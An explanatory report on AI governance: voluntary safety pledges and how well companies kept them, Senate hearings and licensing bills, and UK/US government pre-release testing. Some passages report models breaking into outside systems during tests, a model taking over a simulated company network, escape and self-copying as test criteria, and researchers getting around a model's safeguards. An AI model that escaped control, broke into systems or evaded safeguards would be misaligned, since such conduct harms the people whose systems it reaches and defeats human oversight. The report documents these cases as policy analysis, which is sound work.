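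Companies' own reports can also mislead. Coglianese and Nash describe a US government registry that let companies choose what to report, so companies reported cuts in greenhouse gases while their emissions were rising. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, an analysis of 103 studies of 23 programmes, describes earlier findings on voluntary programmes as inconclusive, partly because most studies looked at only one programme.

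### What carries over to AI

The reasons for caution about the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme apply to AI companies better than the numbers do. AI companies, like chemical companies, share a reputation, and signing a commitment improves a company's image whether or not its behaviour changes. King and Lenox warned that a common code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad firms look alike. Like the early Responsible Care codes, the 2023 White House commitments had loose targets and no penalty for breaking them.

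A 5% cut in energy use, however, can't show how far a promise reduces the risk from an AI model. Chemical emissions are continuous and can be measured in pounds, and plants had to report them before Responsible Care began. No comparable record exists of AI companies' safety practices before July 2023. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so counting them can't distinguish signatories from other companies. There are also too few frontier developers for the statistical methods that work on thousands of plants.

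A small number of companies can make self-regulation easier. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at US nuclear plants. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no US regulator has comparable power over them.

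AI has no proper comparison group, so the remaining evidence comes from individual promises. The four below differed in how precise they were and how easily outsiders could check them.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling the most dangerous future AI systems. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The promise was unusually specific and would have been costly to keep.

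Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered that share to the safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. According to Quartz's account of the story, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its share never came close to 20%. OpenAI had disbanded the team a week before the report, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The company did not immediately respond to Quartz. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

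OpenAI very probably broke this promise, although the evidence comes from unnamed people and second-hand accounts. The company has some room to argue otherwise, because it promised a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and had until July 2027 to deliver it. If its computing power later grew fivefold, that amount would be only 4% of the new total. But it disbanded the team after ten months, and no public figures show that other safety researchers received the rest.

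### Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It had promised the White House a public report on every significant new model in scope. In Seoul in 2024, it had also promised to publish risk assessments and to explain whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. Google called the model its most capable yet, according to Fortune (2025), which makes it hard to argue that the release was not significant.

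Google first explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. After AI governance experts criticised it, the company published a six-page model card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the information on safety tests "meager".

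In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and with several outside groups. But the institute received it only after the release, according to the TIME report quoted in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

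Google was clearly late with its safety report, but it is less certain that it broke a promise. The White House text set no deadline for the report. In Seoul, Google promised only to explain whether government institutes had been involved, not to give them access before release. The "experimental" label is still a poor excuse, because anyone could already use the model for free. A safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and many of them had already started relying on this one before its report appeared.

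The promises gave critics a standard to cite against Google. The company may have intended to publish the card then anyway, so the criticism may not have sped up its release.

### Watermarks on AI-generated images

Companies have a much better record on their promise to mark AI-generated images. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems. They used detection tools to check for machine-readable marks and read each system's documentation. Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) had such marks, but most of the others came from companies that had made no promises to the White House.

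Ten of the systems came from companies that ran their own models in their own services. Eight of the ten marked their images, including the systems from all four White House signatories in the group: Adobe, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI. These four had kept the central part of their promise, at least for the services tested. Google and Stability AI also described their watermarks in their documentation.

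The same ten systems offer a rough comparison, which Rijsbosch and colleagues did not make:

| | Systems tested | Systems with machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|
| White House signatories | 4 | 4 |
| Other companies | 6 | 4 |

With so few companies, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups differed more in the type of mark they used. All four signatories used either an invisible watermark or C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from. Three of the four other companies that marked their images used only ordinary metadata, which is text stored in the file that anyone can delete. The promise may have encouraged better marks, or the signatories may have had more engineers to spare.

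Companies had other reasons to mark images. Models can get worse when developers train them on AI-generated material, so developers benefit from being able to recognise it. The EU AI Act was also going to require machine-readable marks, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although the requirement did not yet apply when the researchers ran their tests.

Even a kept promise may not protect many people from fakes. Social media platforms often strip metadata from images, and other companies that built services on a signatory's model often left out the signatory's marks. The White House text did not require visible labels, and only nine of the 50 systems put them on images. Meta said that it used an invisible watermark, but it had not released the tool for detecting it, so outsiders could not verify this.

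### The accord on election deepfakes

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against AI being used to disrupt elections, as PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year. The companies made eight commitments, including assessing their models for risks to elections, detecting and responding to deceptive content, and telling the public about their policies. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

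*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, checked what the companies had reported a year later. The companies had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. Eighty-five percent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half responded to each of the other two. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

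Six companies responded every time: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research. Some companies gave specific answers. Google, for example, reported contributing €25 million to a fund for fact-checkers. X was much vaguer about detection, saying that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without explaining what they did. The Brennan Center accepted all these statements as true because it could not check them.

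The record is therefore mixed on openness and largely unknown on everything else. The companies had promised the public transparency, and several reported no progress, although the accord didn't specifically require them to answer a senator or a research institute.

It is also hard to tell whether the accord reduced harm. The Brennan Center noted that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. That could be because the companies' precautions worked, or because the fakes were never persuasive enough to change many votes.

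### When promises seem to work

A precise promise helps outsiders only if they can see whether the company is keeping it. OpenAI's pledge contained an exact percentage, but nobody outside the company could see how it divided up its chips, and the public learned about the shortfall from leaks. By contrast, anyone can save an image from a chatbot and run a detection tool on it.

Outside checking seems to work better when someone can act on the findings. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, argues that effective programmes need pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, as well as clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. This would help explain why the nuclear institute did better than Responsible Care. But Responsible Care's disappointing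 results after 2005 give little reason to expect much from certification alone.

Coglianese and Nash also found that voluntary programmes work best when mandatory rules are a real possibility. Before 33/50 began, US regulators had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals it covered. The case studies in Resources suggest that stronger incentives mainly bring in more companies. In Denmark, for instance, firms that broke an energy agreement had to repay a tax rebate, but energy savings were still only 2–8%. In July 2023, American AI companies had some reason to expect federal legislation. They have less reason to expect it under a president who opposes it, though the Congress that takes office in January 2027 may be more willing to legislate.

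Whether a company keeps a promise probably depends most on whether doing so benefits it commercially, but that benefit also makes it harder to credit the promise for what the company does. Chemical firms wanted fewer explosions, and AI developers had their own uses for watermarks, so both might have acted without promising anything. OpenAI's computing pledge, by contrast, would have taken chips that it could otherwise have used for products. Keeping the promises to pause that companies later withdrew or weakened could have hurt their business even more. Promises like these would change a company's behaviour most if it kept them, so they most need someone outside the company who can check them and penalise the company for breaking them.

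## Senate hearings and proposals for an AI oversight body

On 16 May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would check AI companies and license the most powerful AI models. Companies would need a licence to build or release such a model, and the agency could revoke it. Senators and companies have since proposed many versions of this agency, but as of December 2026, Congress has created none.

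### What a hearing can and cannot do

Witnesses at Senate Judiciary Committee hearings testify under oath, so a deliberate lie can be a crime, and the committee publishes a transcript. Members can send written questions afterwards and use the answers to draft bills. But the committee cannot order a company to delay a model, fix a fault or pay a fine. That requires Congress to pass a law, or a regulator or court to act under an existing one.

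In Bovens's terms, a Senate committee is a forum because it can question a company and judge it in public, but its own sanctions are mostly bad publicity. At the May hearing, Altman accounted for OpenAI's past conduct when he testified that it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. But senators and witnesses spent most of the morning discussing future rules, which Bovens would have called consultation.

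The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how easily a witness can avoid detail in seven-minute rounds of questions. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company, and Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities a law should cover, Altman first offered to reply later. Four senators partly made up for this by sending Altman written questions, and his answers are in the printed record. The record also includes an advocacy group's report that takes up more than 1,200 pages.

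### What the three witnesses proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman gave three:

- a licensing agency for AI projects beyond a set level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence
- safety standards with specific tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape
- audits by independent experts, who belong to neither the company nor the agency

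Altman said the easiest way to decide who needed a licence was to look at training compute, with a threshold that could move down as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, though he admitted this was harder to define. His two examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and one that can help create new biological agents. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks.

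He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, rather than for what models could do at the time. Altman's company might therefore not have needed the licence he was asking for to sell any of its products at the time.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, proposed a safety review before any widespread release, modelled on the review of new medicines. The company would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. An agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. Marcus suggested that a company might release a model to a million or ten million people without such a review, but not to a hundred million. He also wanted a cabinet-level US organisation, an international agency and public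 money for safety research.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a general licensing requirement for AI. She wanted Congress to regulate AI by use, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, as the EU planned to do. A company using AI in a high-risk setting would have to assess the system's effects, test it for bias and disclose information about its data and performance. The weakness of this approach is that a general-purpose model has no single use. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or material for election fraud.

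### Which senators wanted an agency

Graham was the most direct supporter of a new agency. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and wanted one "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman and Marcus agreed with him. Montgomery said she didn't think a new agency was needed, though she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised one.

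Senator Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency". He had introduced a bill for a digital commission when he was in the House. Booker also leaned towards creating an agency. Senator Dick Durbin hoped for a US agency but doubted that the government could respond quickly or expertly enough.

The two senators running the hearing were more sceptical. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

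### The later hearings and the closed forums

The same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on 25 July 2023. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Russell proposed a regulator that could remove unsafe systems from the market, and a mandatory off-switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Three years later, several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests.

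By the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law that included licensing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licences for advanced models in high-risk settings. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, stressed how easily models can move between countries. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that half-measures such as transparency and ethics principles leave companies' power and incentives intact.

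The next day the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives attended, as did labour and civil rights leaders. The forums were closed to the press, and senators at the first one could not question the guests aloud. Everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, which was easy to agree to because it committed nobody to a particular rule.

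Closed meetings can encourage candour, but they are a poor way to hold a company to account because the public can't compare what an executive promised with what the company did. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the secrecy at the time. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap based on the forums. It recommended $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research, left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees and did not propose a licensing agency.

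### Four designs from 2023

| Design | Who is covered | What needs permission | Powers of the body | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency (May) | Developers above a capability threshold | Building and releasing such models | Grant and withdraw licences, enforce safety standards | Congress did not create it |
| OpenAI's international authority (May) | The most powerful AI projects in any country | No licence specified, but the authority could restrict deployment | Inspect, require audits, test, set security levels | No such authority exists |
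| Warren–Graham commission (July) | The largest online platforms | Operating as a dominant platform | Make rules, investigate, penalise, revoke licences | The bill died in January 2025 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (September) | Developers of models like GPT-4 and of high-risk AI such as facial recognition | Developing such models | License, audit applicants, work with other enforcers | Remained an outline; its sponsors later wrote a narrower bill |

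The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, from Senators Warren and Graham, was the only one of the four proposals written as a full bill. It was also the least suited to frontier models, because it dealt mainly with competition, privacy and other problems on platforms such as Facebook and Amazon, and a company could have trained a dangerous model without being a dominant platform.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework addressed some of the doubts the two senators had raised in May. It called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to make regulatory capture less likely, and included Hawley's idea of letting people sue AI companies. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. But the framework did not specify how well a model had to do on the tests.

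OpenAI published its international proposal, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, six days after the May hearing. That agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Altman had told senators that the US could start setting international standards alone because of its influence over companies and the supply of advanced chips.

The comparison with nuclear inspection works best for chips, since inspectors could count them and large data centres are hard to hide. Model weights are harder to control than uranium because anyone who steals them can make perfect copies. Inspection also depends on governments letting inspectors in, and Graham told Altman that no world body would get this right without dealing with China. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect a company.

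### Would a licence work?

Licensing can prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt. Prevention matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Licensing also puts the burden on the company, which must satisfy the authority before it can proceed.

The authority then needs a test that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. With results as ambiguous as Anthropic's on biological weapons, an agency would have had to risk either blocking a safe model or approving a dangerous one. In 2023 that was a good reason to be wary of licensing models like GPT-4. The case for some power to stop a model is stronger now that models have broken into real companies' systems, but those break-ins happened during testing, so a licence required only for release would not have prevented them.

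Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Altman worried that it could slow American companies while China advanced, and that OpenAI could afford to follow its rules but a start-up could not. Marcus also warned of rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players". A high threshold for regulation would spare small firms but give up some safety because, as Altman acknowledged, smaller models can still cause great harm.

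Altman expected the cost of training the best models to limit the field to a few companies even without licensing. He saw an advantage in having fewer companies to watch, while Marcus feared that a handful of them would shape what people believe. A safety regulator doesn't address that kind of power, which is one reason Blumenthal also brought up antitrust law.

Kennedy unintentionally raised the problem of finding independent experts when he asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend people. A regulator that relies on an industry for staff and technical advice may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce that risk, but they also leave fewer eligible candidates who know how frontier models work.

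Existing agencies can deal with much of the harm AI already causes. As Montgomery pointed out, a lender that discriminates is responsible whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Senator Chris Coons replied that these agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, so a new body need not replace the old ones. The clearest gap in 2023 was that no agency was responsible for examining a frontier model before release.

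Hawley instead proposed a federal right to sue, which would need no regulator and could make companies more careful in advance. Marcus objected that a case can take a decade and that existing law doesn't deal well with harms such as mass misinformation, where no single false statement does much damage. A right to sue would also be worth little after a catastrophe that cost more than the company could pay. Lawsuits and licences therefore suit different harms, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework sensibly included both.

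### Altman's change of position

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again, before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. The hearing was about winning the AI race with China. Altman said it would be "disastrous" for the US to require government approval before companies release powerful AI systems, and he asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". Two years earlier he had told Kennedy that a model should have to pass specific tests before a company could deploy it.

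Altman's positions in 2023 and 2025 partly overlap. In 2023 he wanted licences only for future, more powerful models, and he already feared losing ground to China. In 2025 he still accepted some regulation. But OpenAI's models had become much more capable by then, so by his earlier argument the time for licensing should have been getting closer.

One explanation is that Altman learned from experience that approval would be slower or less useful than he had thought. Another is that supporting a licence had few consequences for OpenAI in 2023, when the scheme was hypothetical, and would have had more in 2025. Political incentives had also changed, since the Trump administration wanted fewer rules. An outsider can't tell which mattered most, but the change shows that a company's support for regulation in general is a poor guide to which law it will accept.

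### The FRONTIER Act

Most of the main proposals of 2026 would let companies release models without a licence but give the government ways to examine or stop those models. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

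The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
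| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a government-licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

The bill licenses assessors rather than models. An assessor must be independent of the AI industry and must judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which is harder than judging whether the developer follows its own policy. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold a bad one. But the developer hires the assessor, and the bill protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits if a model they examined causes a catastrophe.

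The bill's standard for adequacy is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines this risk as a foreseeable chance that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make a weapon or by escaping control. A company that expects enormous benefits could use them to justify a considerable risk, and the assessor would have to weigh the two without an agreed way to measure either.

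Under the bill, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for most violations. The bill sets no specific fine for ignoring an assessor's advice, although later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Its strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the government served it on the company. Because the power covers internal use, it could have applied to a model that broke out during testing, if the danger was great enough.

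The thresholds leave two gaps. A laboratory could spend $5 billion on AI, earn nothing and avoid the duties of a large developer, because a company must pass both the spending and the revenue tests to count as large. Regulators also could not lower the compute threshold, only raise it. Altman had said in 2023 that such a threshold might need to come down as training became more efficient, since a dangerous model might then need fewer operations.

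The fine for failing to register is also weak. At $10,000 a day, it comes to $3.65 million a year, about 1% of what the smallest of the large developers spends on AI in an average year.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

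### The Senate's bills

Senators have proposed several designs for an AI oversight body since 2023. In December 2024, a few weeks before the congressional term ended, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered only extreme threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office.

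Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is closer to a licence. Developers would have to give safety data to an Energy Department programme and could not deploy a high-risk model without complying, according to CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems*. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

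Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, put forward two plans to give the government access to AI models before release. In July 2026 Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require the most advanced models to be tested in a secure environment. The bill defines these models by how well they perform tasks that pose serious risks, the kind of threshold Altman preferred in 2023. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* noted that a model could be released before the National Security Agency finished its tests, for which the bill allows 21 days. The government might therefore learn that a model was dangerous only after its release.

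Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Because the Senate did not vote, the objection showed only that the bill had at least one opponent.

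Cruz was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who considered Cruz's bill the only one with a chance before 2027. Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could block unsafe models, and the draft would override state AI laws.

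Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. The bipartisan talks had stalled by then, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. It was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections.

### Proposals from the companies

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model without first going to court. That difference could be decisive in an emergency, although requiring a court's approval would better protect companies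 from a careless or politically motivated order.

Anthropic's draft also would not have required model evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could draw on the companies' own experts and update its rules faster than Congress. It would be more exposed to capture than a government agency, because the companies it judged would also be its members. Like the American nuclear industry's institute, it would need a regulator with real power behind it, so it is better seen as an addition to a regulator than as a replacement.

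### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and Warner's bills. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, but he or any other senator can still block a request for unanimous consent, and most bills otherwise need 60 votes to get through the Senate. A bill would also need the signature of Trump, who has opposed federal AI legislation, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

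## Government testing of AI models before release

Governments don't need a new law to examine a model before its release if the company gives them access. Britain and the United States have mostly relied on such voluntary access since November 2023, when governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England.

### What the Bletchley Park summit produced

The summit produced two texts, and the companies took part in only one. On 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They recognised that frontier models could cause serious harm and that developers had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them. The declaration created no legal duty for any country, and no company signed it.

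On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing: ten countries (not including China), the EU, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out what they agreed. It is a statement by the British chair, which the participants did not sign.

The participants accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Developers kept responsibility for testing their own models, while governments recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Governments also planned to build their own testing capacity and share results with other countries where they safely could. In a press release, the UK government described this as a move away from responsibility for determining safety "sitting solely with the companies".

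The statement set out an ambition but gave governments nothing to enforce. No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the statement didn't cover what should happen if a test went badly. The governments' role in external testing also covered only models "developed within their countries". Other governments were still responsible for protecting their own citizens but gained no right of access. Most of the models Britain wanted to test came from American companies, so Britain would depend on those companies' goodwill for access.

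### How a government test works

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a government taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The US announced its own institute the same week and put it inside NIST.

A company and an institute first agree on terms, often in a memorandum that also covers confidentiality. The company then usually lets the testers query a near-final version of the model on its servers, so the weights stay with the company. Testers mainly want to know what the model could help someone do and how well its safeguards prevent that.

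Testers need different versions of a model to assess its capabilities and its safeguards. A model that refuses every question about pathogens reveals little about what it knows, so a developer may supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes this arrangement in the US agreements of May 2026. To test the safeguards, testers need the version that customers will use, which the company may still be changing days before release.

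Government testers ask the model questions written by experts, or give it tools and a long task to complete. They report their findings to the developer. The UK and US AI Safety Institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. Neither institute can order a company to delay a release.

### The argument over access in 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing Britain's AI Safety Institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and how it would give feedback.

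In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to testing before release. OpenAI and Meta had not, although both were about to release new models, and Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without such testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies facing burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Google DeepMind said the British institute had access to some of its most capable models.

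None of these companies had clearly broken its word. The Bletchley statement contained no promise to hand over models, and Sunak's "early or priority" access could include access to a model already on sale. Clegg's objection also had some support in the statement, which emphasised each government's role in testing models developed in its own country. But the way Sunak's government had presented the agreement gave the public reason to expect more.

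The dispute eased that summer. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing it in June, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

### New agreements and new names

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

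That autumn, the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The Claude report came out 28 days after the model's release, and the o1 report 13 days after. The developers had received the findings earlier, but customers deciding whether to use either model on its first day could not consult the reports.

Both institutes then changed their names and priorities. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. It now focuses on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government signed further agreements with OpenAI that July and with Google DeepMind in December. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and helping American industry.

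On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Meta was not among them. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

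### What one published evaluation found

In April 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Some of the tests were self-contained puzzles in which the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

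The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

The model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that it could do so, but not how reliably, because the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. No one was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-protected company.

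The evaluation had no visible effect on the release, because Anthropic had announced its restrictions six days before the institute published. It was still useful as an outside check. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell freely may be advertising it, but the institute ran its own tests and found that the model's abilities had jumped.

### The tests and the ban on Fable 5

In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

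Three days after the launch, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail.

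Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other developers, and found that they could do what the report described. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also noted that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge.

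Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The testers had no power to stop the release, but the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used a power written for exports to take the model off the market. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. Its section on model testing expressly gave agencies no authority to require licenses or approval.

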